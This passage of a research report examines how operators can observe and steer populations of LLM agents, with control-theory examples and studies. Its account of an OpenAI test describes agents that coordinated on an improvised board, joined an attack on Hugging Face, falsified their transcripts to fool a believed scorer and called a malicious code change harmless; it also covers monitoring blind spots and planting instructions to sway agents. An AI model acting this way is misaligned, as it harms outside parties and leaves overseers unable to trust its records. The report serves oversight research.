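Forecasting which agents will pair up is much harder. In a typical hour, 4.2% of the pairs that were in contact but not yet lasting became lasting. The rate was about 5.5% when both agents had expressed similar and unusually strong traits at their first contact. This difference is real, but it would rarely help anyone choose the right pair. The same cue did not predict lasting pairs in ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout.

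An operator can expect the meaning of a closed conversation to stay near its starting point while the wording changes. This may not hold for agents with web access, because they keep receiving new information. The evidence on how long agents survive supports little more than rough comparisons between set-ups. For example, agents told to be creative survived for a much shorter time.

All these forecasts assume that the rules and membership will change no more than they did in earlier runs. The Emergence agents could change both, but they mostly wrote new laws. None of their towns ran longer than 16 days.

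## Can observers tell what the collective is doing?

Observers can read everything the agents write and still not know what the population is doing or why. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from the records, which requires different states to produce different records. Even a system of two agents may not be observable.

### A dashboard with a blind spot

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be the deviations of two agents from normal. The agents are identical and influence each other equally:

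*x*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1) = 0.8 *x*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) − 0.3 *x*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

*x*<sub>2</sub>(*t* + 1) = 0.8 *x*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) − 0.3 *x*<sub>1</sub>(*t*)

The minus signs mean that each agent moves away from the other's position. Adding the equations shows that the average of the two deviations halves every round, and subtracting them shows that the gap between the agents grows by a factor of 1.1 each round.

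Suppose the agents start at 0.01 and −0.01, and the operator's dashboard records only their average. The dashboard will show zero in every round, while the gap between the agents grows from 0.02 to about 0.9 after 40 rounds. It would also show zero if both agents were behaving normally, so no analysis of its record could tell the two cases apart.

For *n* agents that follow a linear rule *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>*t*</sub>, with a record *y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *Cx*<sub>*t*</sub>, the system is observable exactly when the rows of

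*C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*<sup>*n*−1</sup>

include *n* independent ones. Here *C* is (½, ½) and *CA* is (¼, ¼). The second reading is always half the first, so it adds no information.

Recording agent 1 alone would work better than recording the average of both. Two readings are enough to calculate where agent 2 started:

*x*<sub>2</sub>(0) = [0.8 *x*<sub>1</sub>(0) − *x*<sub>1</sub>(1)] / 0.3

Dividing by 0.3 more than triples any error in the second reading, but the dashboard no longer has a blind spot. The blind spot came from the symmetry between the agents. If one responded slightly more strongly than the other, the average would start to move once the gap was large enough. Copies of one model may be nearly symmetric in this way.

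### Reading is not explaining

Now suppose the operator records both agents and sees their deviations grow by 10% a round in opposite directions. The record would be the same whether the agents were pushing each other apart, as in the equations above, or each was drifting independently, with *x*(*t* + 1) = 1.1 *x*(*t*).

Cutting the link between the agents solves the problem if they are pushing each other apart, because each deviation then shrinks to 0.8 times its size every round, but it changes nothing if they are drifting independently. The operator can find out which is happening by resetting agent 2 to zero and watching agent 1 for a round. A complete record gives the state, but explaining the agents' behavior also requires knowing what would have happened if something had been different.

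### The case for legibility

Agents built on language models leave much richer records than two numbers. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, propose using populations of these agents to study artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. They argue that systems complex enough for this are usually too opaque to question, and that transparent ones are too simple. In a cellular automaton, for example, anyone can look up a cell's next state in a small table of fixed rules.

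No such table exists for a language model, but the agents communicate in ordinary language. People can read their messages and memory files, watch a new tool spread from one agent to others, and ask an agent why it acted or did nothing. Researchers can also edit a memory file and rerun the system, which can help them distinguish between two explanations.

Najarro and colleagues list six sources of evidence. Three concern the inside of a model: which inputs or components caused an output, which concepts its internal numbers represent, and which circuits carry out a computation. The others are the agent's behaviour, its own account of its reasoning, and the traces it leaves in the shared environment, such as files and tool calls.

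They acknowledge that an agent's account of itself can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking it against the other sources. They support their argument with a survey of existing systems, but do not measure how well observers understand those systems. The argument is weakest where they infer from readable messages that the collective is understandable, because a message can be clear without affecting any agent.

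### Agents that talk past one another

In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) studied whether agents respond to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They collected about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in early 2026. Most agents varied what they wrote from post to post, so the discussions looked lively.

To check whether a comment was about its post, they removed common words such as "the" and calculated

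*J* = (words that appear in both) / (words that appear in either).

They then subtracted the average *J* between the same comment and ten random posts. By this measure, 65% of comments had no more in common with their own post than with the random ones. Because a comment can discuss a post's topic in different words, they also compared meanings. In their sample, 56% of comments shared no words with the post, and only 29% of those were noticeably closer to it in meaning. About 40% of the sample therefore failed both tests.

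Only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. These replies were more relevant, and just 27% of them shared no words with the comment they answered. The agents could apparently respond to one another but seldom did.

Shekkizhar and Earle also had a language model classify 2,000 comments, and it labelled 28% as spam and 22% as off-topic. They chose three-quarters of the sample from comments that scored zero or less for relevance, so these percentages don't apply to Moltbook as a whole. A second model agreed on the category for only about two-thirds of the 200 comments it checked.

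The study shows that heavy traffic and fluent text are poor evidence that agents are exchanging ideas, but it doesn't rule out that the agents influenced one another. An agent might post a generic comment but save the original post in its memory and act on it later, and the researchers had no access to the agents' memories or prompts.

### Messages that people struggled to read

Messages can also strongly influence other agents while being hard for people to follow. In one of the simulated towns in the previous section, agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test that each was supposed to complete alone.

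In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had used an improvised message board. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

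The agents wrote many messages as strings of words joined by underscores. The first message on the board ended in `NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent that wrote it had been assigned a software bug whose output no other part of the program used, and was seeking suggestions. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

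The investigators found them harder. The name PHASEONE appeared throughout the board, and the investigators first took it for a phase of a joint project. They learned that it was an agent only on their third visit to OpenAI.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They could work out what each agent knew, and when, by finding where in the transcripts agents wrote or read a message. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time. They checked this method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

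Combining the two sources showed how a convention spread. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, the second because the main list of messages had become too long. Several hours later, another agent looked at a mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. The board alone would have shown mailboxes appearing, but not which agents had copied the idea.

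Observers could also describe how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. According to their recorded reasoning, they hoped to learn how the test was scored and were generally inclined to help their peers.

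The first set of transcripts would have been a poor basis for these conclusions. OpenAI had chosen its roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion. To check the set's coverage, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face to an author, while a more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. In a larger test, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

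OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of about six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages, though one miss in a sample of 100 barely supports a figure of 95% on its own. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

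Many agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had no such scorer, but the belief led some agents to falsify the record by making a transcript show one command when a different one had run. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such false entries. The cases investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They found no sign that agents had tried to disguise their written reasoning, which makes that part of the record more useful.

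The investigators had a harder time establishing causes. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and the investigators don't know why. They also struggled to tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not question it or rerun part of the incident with one thing changed. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests mainly on what the agents wrote at the time.

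### AI analysts and their errors

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. *TerraLingua*, the simulated world in which agents live, die and leave notes, uses a more standardised version of this approach. Its "AI Anthropologist" is a set of language models that study the logs after a run ends, so its judgments cannot influence the agents.

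The AI Anthropologist first labels events in each agent's log, such as cooperation or aggression, and then checks the labels against the log. The software gives every pair of agents a score for their contacts: 0.1 for seeing each other, 0.5 for a message, 5 for exchanging an artefact and 10 for being parent and child. It uses these scores to identify communities. The AI Anthropologist then reads each community's combined logs, which can reveal patterns that no single log contains. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read an artefact from that community, compared with 6% of outsiders. Some of this difference may result from how the software defines communities, since exchanging artefacts counts heavily towards belonging to the same one.

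To reduce errors, the AI Anthropologist scores each artefact's novelty five times and averages the results, and the analysis of how artefacts descend from one another leaves out links with a confidence below 0.7. If the five scores vary independently, averaging cuts the random error by more than half. But if the model consistently rates a certain kind of artefact one point too high, the average will also be one point too high. Having an observer check its own labels has a similar weakness. An outside standard is better at catching errors that repeat across scores or checks, and the researchers also compared the AI Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments.

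AI analysts made such errors in the Hugging Face investigation. One left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analyst did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

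The wording of the analyst's instructions also affected the estimates. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from an AI classifier and includes agents that only helped prepare the attack.

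The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have detected any. Using a different model from the agents' would reduce this risk, as in *TerraLingua*, where Claude models studied agents that ran on a DeepSeek model. Investigators could also plant known events in a log and count how many the analyst finds.

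The best-supported findings, such as who wrote a message and roughly when, are those the investigators could check against something other than an analyst's opinion. Claims about motives or how sophisticated the coordination was depend much more on the analysts' judgment.

### Finding out in time

An accurate reconstruction of events may come too late to help. On 11 July, attacking Hugging Face went from a minority activity on the board in the early morning to the main one by the afternoon. A full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to METR, as reported by The Decoder.

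Message volume is a cruder signal, but it can reveal a problem faster. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the same software before the test began. On 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. The volume of traffic showed that something was wrong before anyone had understood the messages, but it did not explain the cause. OpenAI wiped the old messages on 6 July and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new board.

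## Can a population of agents be steered?

An operator can steer a population of agents if the available inputs affect the part of the state that needs to change. A single instruction to all agents may be enough to lower an error rate, but changing how the agents differ from one another can require a separate instruction for almost every agent. A small change in input can also have no effect, while a slightly larger one moves the whole population to a different state.

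### One instruction for two agents

A linear system with inputs follows the rule

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>*t*</sub> + *Bu*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the operator sends in round *t* and *B* gives its effect on each agent. The system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other. Rudolf Kalman found a test for this around 1960. If the state consists of *n* numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the columns of

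*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B*

include *n* independent ones.

Suppose that each of two agents keeps half of its own deviation from normal and adds a fifth of the other's, and that the operator sends both the same instruction. The rows of *A* are then (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), and *B* is (1, 1). *AB* is (0.7, 0.7), a multiple of *B*, so the matrix with columns *B* and *AB* has only one independent column, or a rank of 1. The test requires a rank of 2, so the pair is not controllable.

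The operator can still steer the average of the two deviations, because each round the average is multiplied by 0.7 and the instruction is added to it. But the instruction can't change the gap between the agents, because of the same symmetry that kept the gap off the dashboard. The gap shrinks to 0.3 times its size each round, whatever the operator sends. This does no harm if the agents are supposed to behave alike, since a gap of 1 falls below 0.01 within four rounds. It is a problem if one agent is supposed to write code while the other looks for faults in it. No shared instruction could have stopped the gap from growing in the previous section's pair, where it grew by 10% a round.

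Sending the instruction to agent 1 alone makes the pair controllable, because *B* = (1, 0) and *AB* = (0.5, 0.2) are independent. If both agents start at 0, the operator can bring agent 2 to 1 and return agent 1 to 0 in two rounds by sending 5 and then −2.5. Controllability guarantees that the pair can reach this state, but not that it can stay there. One round later agent 2 drops to 0.5, and under any steady input it settles at 40% of agent 1's value.

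Real agents allow an easier solution, because a message can address them by name. A message that tells agent 1 to write and agent 2 to check counts as two separate inputs in the equations.

### How many agents need their own instructions?

Kalman's test requires the strength of every link, which is rarely known for a large network, and *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* (2019) adds that such calculations are numerically unstable. In 2011, Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed how to calculate the smallest number of driver nodes using only a map of who influences whom. Driver nodes in a population of agents are the agents that must receive independent instructions from outside. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reviews this result.

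The method selects as many links as possible, with the restriction that no two may start at the same agent or end at the same agent. If it can select *M* links in a network of *N* agents, the number of drivers is

max(1, *N* − *M*),

and the drivers are the agents that no selected link points to. When a link points to every agent, a single driver is enough.

In a chain of 100 agents, where each passes messages to the next, the method selects all 99 links, so the operator needs to direct only the first agent. If one coordinator instead sends messages to 99 assistants, the method can select only one link, because all the links start at the coordinator. The operator then has to direct 99 of the 100 agents. The assistants all receive the same thing from the coordinator, just as the two agents did from the operator.

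According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), the number of drivers depends mainly on how many links each node has. Sparse networks with a few hubs need the most drivers, and dense, even networks need only a few. The smallest set of drivers is usually not unique (*Control hubs of complex networks and a polynomial-time identification algorithm*, 2022), so an operator may have some choice of which set to use. *Structural controllability of complex networks based on preferential matching* (2013) found sets made up of well-connected nodes, although early work had suggested that drivers tend to avoid hubs. It showed that this tendency depends on the direction of the links.

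These counts depend on whether agents have memory. The figure of 99 drivers holds if an agent's state has no direct effect on its own next state. But AI agents carry their state forward, which adds a link from every agent to itself. The method can then select all 100 of these self-links, and the required number of drivers drops to 1.

Neither figure is reliable for copies of one model, because the method's answer holds for almost all link strengths but can fail when some are exactly equal. If all the assistants keep exactly the same share of their own state, the operator can't steer them independently through the coordinator and needs 99 drivers again.

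If the agents are nearly identical, control is possible but may require very large instructions. Suppose that agent 2 in the two-agent example keeps 0.51 of its deviation while agent 1 keeps 0.5. *AB* becomes (0.7, 0.71), so the rank is 2 and a shared instruction can, in theory, create any gap between them. To have agent 1 at 0 and agent 2 at 1 after two rounds, the operator must send 100 and then −70, and both agents reach 100 after the first round. A linear description of a language model is unlikely to hold over that range.

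Most operators, however, don't need full controllability. They may only need to shift the average behavior of all 99 assistants, which a single instruction to the coordinator can do.

### An experiment with rewards and controls

Linear models also assume that a population responds in proportion to the size of the push. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, independent researcher Qian (2026) tested a similar assumption on groups of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. He pre-registered the experiment, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before the runs they covered.

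In each of 18 rounds, the agents chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position *k* paid a reward of

*g* × (12 − |*k* − 12|),

which is zero at position 0 and peaks at 12*g* at position 12. Position 0 was the target, where the designer wanted the agents to be, and it paid a separate control bonus *γ*. Agents also earned 1 for sitting with their neighbours. Every agent saw the payouts and its neighbours' positions, but the labels of the positions were shuffled differently for each agent so that a liking for some label could not bias the group. Qian combined three values of *g* with three of *γ* and ran each combination eight times, for 72 runs in total.

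The prediction came from mean-field theory. If *V* is the variance of the agents' positions, their average distance from the target should be proportional to

*V* × *g* / *γ*.

With *V* and *g* held constant, tripling the bonus should reduce the distance to a third. The law includes the variance *V* because it describes a kind of selection, which needs some variety among the agents. Qian therefore decided in advance that the law applied only where *V* was at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for agents scattered evenly over all the positions.

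No run met this condition. The highest variance was 4.85 and the median was zero, because the agents nearly always gathered in one place. The table shows their average distance from the target.

| Control bonus *γ* | Peak reward of 3 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round of all eight runs. Otherwise, most groups ended up on or near the reward peak.

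Qian retired the law without calling it falsified. His rules required at least six of the nine combinations to have enough variance, and none did, so the verdict was "cannot answer". The law applies only to agents that stay spread out, and these didn't, so the experiment couldn't test it. He had also tried two earlier versions with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. In one, any effect of the reward was too weak to distinguish from noise. In the other, the agents scattered as if they couldn't read the payouts. The law may still be correct for some population, but he has not found one.

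The design explains much of the result. Copies of one model read the same payouts, and an agent that always chose the highest payout would pick position 0 when the bonus was larger and position 12 when it was smaller. Agents with different goals might switch at different points. If their switching points were spread evenly between bonuses of 5 and 15, each increase of 1 in that range would move another 10% of them, so the population would respond smoothly. Qian suggests that mixed goals could produce the missing variance, but he tested only one model and no more than 20 agents at a time.

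### What a regulator would see

In Qian's experiment, the response changed somewhere between a bonus of 0.77 times the peak reward and a bonus of 2 times the peak reward. Qian describes the change as a step at the point where the bonus equals the peak reward, but he tested no bonus in that range, so his results can't show exactly where it happened.

In three combinations, the bonus was 0.67 to 0.75 times the peak reward. Of their 24 runs, 20 ended within three positions of the reward peak, three ended near the target, and one settled about halfway between the two. The chance of success may therefore rise gradually even if each group moves all at once. A researcher could measure that rise by running hundreds of replicates, but a regulator with one live market would see only whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

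In all three combinations, the successful run used the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a run's set-up. If the seed made no difference, this would happen only once in 64 times. The starting arrangement therefore probably influenced where the group went, but it wasn't the only factor, because with a slightly larger bonus the group with that seed went to the reward peak instead.

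In such a system, a regulator who raises a fine in several small steps and sees no effect could easily conclude that fines don't work, when the next increase might have been enough. Relaxing a rule is riskier, because the next reduction could do harm even if all the earlier ones were harmless.

Qian also compared two small changes, starting from a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4. Raising the bonus by 0.5 achieved nothing, while lowering *g* by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2, brought every group to the target. He labels this comparison exploratory, and it was uneven because lowering *g* cut the peak reward by 6, twelve times as much as the bonus rose. A large enough bonus also worked, as the table shows.

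Reversing a change may not reverse its effect. The S-shaped curve that De Marzo and colleagues measured in groups choosing between two opinions illustrates this. Suppose the majority force is 1.5, most agents choose the option the regulator doesn't want, and an incentive acts like the bias *h* in that curve. The table shows the share of a large group that chooses the wanted option once the group has settled.

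| Incentive *h* | While raising the incentive | While lowering it again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.13 | 17% | 96% |
| 0.15 | 96% | 96% |

The regulator can withdraw the incentive after the jump and keep nearly all of the benefit. But if a temporary incentive pushed the group into a harmful state, removing it would not bring the group back. The regulator would have to push the group past the tipping point in the other direction.

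In this model, the response grows as the jump approaches, from 2 percentage points for the first 0.05 to 5 points for the last 0.03 before the jump. This growth could serve as a warning, but agents that follow payouts as strictly as Qian's might not show it.

### Minorities that overturn a convention

Another way to move a population is to add agents that never change their choice. Ashery and colleagues tested this in the naming game, where two agents at a time try to pick the same word. They started with populations in which every agent's memory contained only the same word, then added committed agents that always used a different one. With enough of them, the whole population switched to the new word. With fewer, it settled into a mixture of the two words.

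The number needed depended on the model and on which word was already in use. In the table, a model's "strong" word is the one its populations choose more often when they start from scratch.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the strong word | Needed to overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
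| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak word without any outside push. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

The Llama 3 result is striking because a single dissenter among 48 agents takes part in only about 2% of each other agent's meetings. But the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings, while agents running the other models remembered five, and the shorter memory may have made them easier to sway. For the other models, the researchers counted only changes within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

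An operator could use a committed minority to replace a bad convention without retraining any model. If the 2% threshold also held in a population of 10,000, 200 committed agents would be enough. The operator could probably remove them afterwards, because most of the conventions remained stable without committed agents in separate runs. However, larger populations might need a larger share of committed agents, because chance fluctuations average out and so help a minority less.

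An attacker could steer the population in the same way, for example by planting instructions in a few agents' inputs. The mechanism works regardless of who controls the agents, so a population that is easy to correct this way is also easy to corrupt. An operator can make an attack harder by choosing good conventions that the agents also tend towards on their own. With Llama 3, an attacker would then need to control six agents instead of one.

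### Agents, links and the shared environment

An operator can change the agents, the links between them or the environment they share. In the earlier linear example, a shared deviation grew by a factor of 1.10 a round when each agent had 12 neighbours. Any of the changes in the table would make the deviation shrink.

| Where the operator intervenes | Change | New factor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Each agent keeps 0.35 of its own deviation instead of 0.5 | 0.95 |
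| Links | Each agent has 9 neighbours instead of 12 | 0.95 |
| Environment | A check on shared files removes 15% of every deviation each round | 0.935 |

Changing the agents works only if the operator controls enough of them. If half of the agents, and half of every agent's neighbours, belong to another company that leaves them unchanged, the factor is about 1.03 and deviations still grow. Instructions also give only imprecise control. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a study of simulated markets in which language-model agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes to harmless-looking wording in their instructions affected how far prices rose.

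Cutting links between agents limits how far a mistake can spread, but it also limits the spread of good ideas. Agents may rebuild what an operator removes, as OpenAI's test agents did with their message board. Shortening agents' memory reduced divergence in the committee experiments.

One reason to work on the environment is that no operator controls every agent in it. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, some because their captains don't want to hurt the animals and some because they fear a fine. The other ten keep fishing and bring home the day's catch. If this keeps happening, fewer captains will turn back. Bariach and Law argue that well-behaved AI agents could lose out to others in the same way, and that society should invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under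 which agents interact as in training each family of models.

Their argument is by analogy, but Qian's experiment gives it some support. Changing only the payouts moved copies of the same model from one end of the range to the other. The boat example also illustrates why a real population might respond more gradually than Qian's did, since captains who care about whales and captains who care about fines have different reasons to turn back.

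Price caps, rate limits and permissions control agents in different ways. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other's prices and drove an out-of-print biology book to $23,698,655.93. A price cap would have stopped the climb at a known level without anyone having to understand either program, although it is harder to prove that a limit keeps a whole system stable. A rate limit slows the growth of a deviation, which leaves more time to respond. A deviation that grows by 10% a round doubles in about 7 rounds, which takes 7 minutes if a round lasts a minute and over an hour if agents may act only once every 10 minutes. Permissions limit which agreements agents can act on. If no agent can write to the payroll system, the agents can't change anyone's pay even if they all agree to, as long as the restriction holds.

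The rules of a market also determine how much small differences matter. Elsewhere in Qian's experiment, three agents with sensors of different quality bet against one another for 40 rounds. The agent with the best sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the money in all five repetitions. Two agents with identical information should have finished with equal amounts, but they did in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. He attributes this to all-in bets, where one unlucky difference can be permanent, and mentions that smaller bets or a minimum level of wealth could avoid it.

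Designers could build such rules in from the beginning. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss economies organised around a common mission and auctions that would allocate resources fairly among agents. They expect the current course to lead instead to a vast agent economy that arises spontaneously and is closely connected to the human one.

Somebody also needs the authority to set the rules. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as markets do, so that a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can go to someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

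## What can still not be measured at scale?

Six problems limit what anyone can measure in a population of thousands of agents. The agents in one run are not independent, their agreement may come from a shared model, and serious failures may be too rare to appear in tests. Small groups may behave differently from large ones, models change during a study, and no one sees the whole of a system whose agents have different owners. More funding would allow repeat runs, larger groups and fixed copies of models. Studying emergence and very rare failures would also require new methods, and observing a whole system with several owners would require access to other companies' records.

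### Why 1,000 agents may count as 20

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 agents in a run make a serious error. If the agents were independent, an operator could expect an error rate of 10% in the next run, give or take about 2 percentage points. But these agents have read one another's messages, so a single mistake may have caused many of the errors. Treating such results as independent is called pseudoreplication. To avoid it, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends finding the level at which random conditions are drawn again. For a population of interacting agents, that level is the whole run.

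If each agent's result has variance *σ*² and any two results have correlation *r*, the average over *N* agents has variance

*σ*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*.

An average over *n* independent agents has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1,000/50.95, or about 20.

| Correlation between agents | 100 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | 10,000 agents count as |
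|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.05 a million agents provide no more information than 20 independent ones. In the example above, the forecast for the next run would be uncertain by about 13 points instead of 2.

The correlation between agents' errors matters only for forecasts of new runs, since the share of the 1,000 agents that went wrong in this run is known exactly. A single run is not enough to measure that correlation, because a shared mistake that raises every agent's chance of error produces the same results as independent agents that err more often.

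### A test with cloned agents

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested how conversation affects copies of one model. In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model with the same prompt and settings had to divide a budget, either $10 million of community grants or $5 million for a company's move to AI. Half received a memo that favoured one set of priorities, and the other half a memo that favoured another. In the main condition, the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always within their own half. In the control condition, they received the same memos but never talked.

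Each agent filled in a ten-question personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the task. Zheng and colleagues added up the changes in its five trait scores. The total change averaged 1.68 points in the grants task and 1.63 in the company task with conversation, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 without it. The difference was about 0.92 points in both tasks, or 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

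Agents that spent the same number of steps writing alone also changed, by 1.45 and 1.43 points, which accounts for about three quarters of the difference. The extra effect of having a partner was too small to distinguish from chance.

Agents can also change during a run without becoming correlated with each other. Zheng and colleagues estimated the correlation between agents in the same run at −0.08 to 0.13, and the highest value came from a condition in which the agents never interacted. With only five to eight runs per condition, such estimates have a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.09 even if the true correlation is zero. The study therefore shows that agents change as they run, but its estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the correlation.

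Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each interacting population as one replicate and comparing it with a matching run without interaction. This is sensible even without a reliable figure for the correlation between agents, because a correlation of only 0.01 would make 10,000 agents statistically equivalent to about 99 independent ones.

With enough money, large systems of simple agents could be measured. The main experiment took about 90 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, or at most 2.3 hours for each of the 40 runs in which agents talked. At the same computing time per agent, 30 runs with 10,000 agents would take about 84,000 hours, or roughly $250,000 at $3 an hour. Agents that do long, difficult work cost much more to run. Thirty repeats of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would produce nearly 4 trillion tokens.

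Whether 30 runs are enough depends on how much the runs vary. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 periods from a real one. At a strict significance level of 1%, samples of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.91 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 260 runs and 260 periods. But the number of comments in the simulated forum varied by only about 46 around an average of 904, so a comparison of two versions of that simulation, with 30 runs of each, could detect a change of less than 5% in the average number of comments.

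Repeated runs must also be able to differ. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times at temperature 0, and the answers hardly varied between repeats. Treating each model's 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Researchers who repeat a population run need to vary something that would also vary in use, such as the random seed or the agents' starting memories.

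### Agreement without influence

Copies of one model may agree only because each would have given the same answer alone. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes two measurements to help distinguish this from agreement that arises because the copies influence one another.

One is the coupling gain, which measures how strongly an agent responds to another's opinion. The agent holds an opinion between 0 and 100, learns a neighbour's opinion and then gives an updated one. Yang varied only the neighbour's stated opinion and fitted a straight line to the agent's answers:

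*γ* = (change in the agent's updated opinion) / (change in the neighbour's stated opinion)

The gain is how far an agent's opinion moves when its neighbour's does, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally far). Across five models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.43, so raising the neighbour's opinion by 10 points raised the agent's by 1.5 to 4.3 points. Rewording the prompt made little difference. However, a number attributed to no one had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion (0.50 compared with 0.47 for DeepSeek). The gain therefore seems to measure how a model weighs any number it reads, rather than social influence in particular.

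The other measurement is a validity test. Researchers start several groups with different average opinions and check whether the starting average affects the final one. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average at the start and *p* is the answer the model gives on its own, the final average is

*m* = (1 − *κ*)*m*<sub>0</sub> + *κp*,

where *κ* is the weight of the model's own answer. A slope near 1 means that the group kept its starting average, while a slope near 0 means that it ended in the same place wherever it began.

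Claude groups that discussed whether the Earth is flat started with an average agreement of about 48 and ended near 2, with a slope of −0.07. On remote work, groups of all four models in this test stayed within about a point of their starting average. An answer near 0 might only reflect the end of the scale, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (71). Qwen groups converged on 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages.

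These results complicate a 2023 finding by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues, who attributed consensus among agents to an inherent bias towards accuracy. According to Yang, that explanation combines two mechanisms whose balance depends on the model: agents average their opinions on debatable questions and move towards the model's own answer on settled ones.

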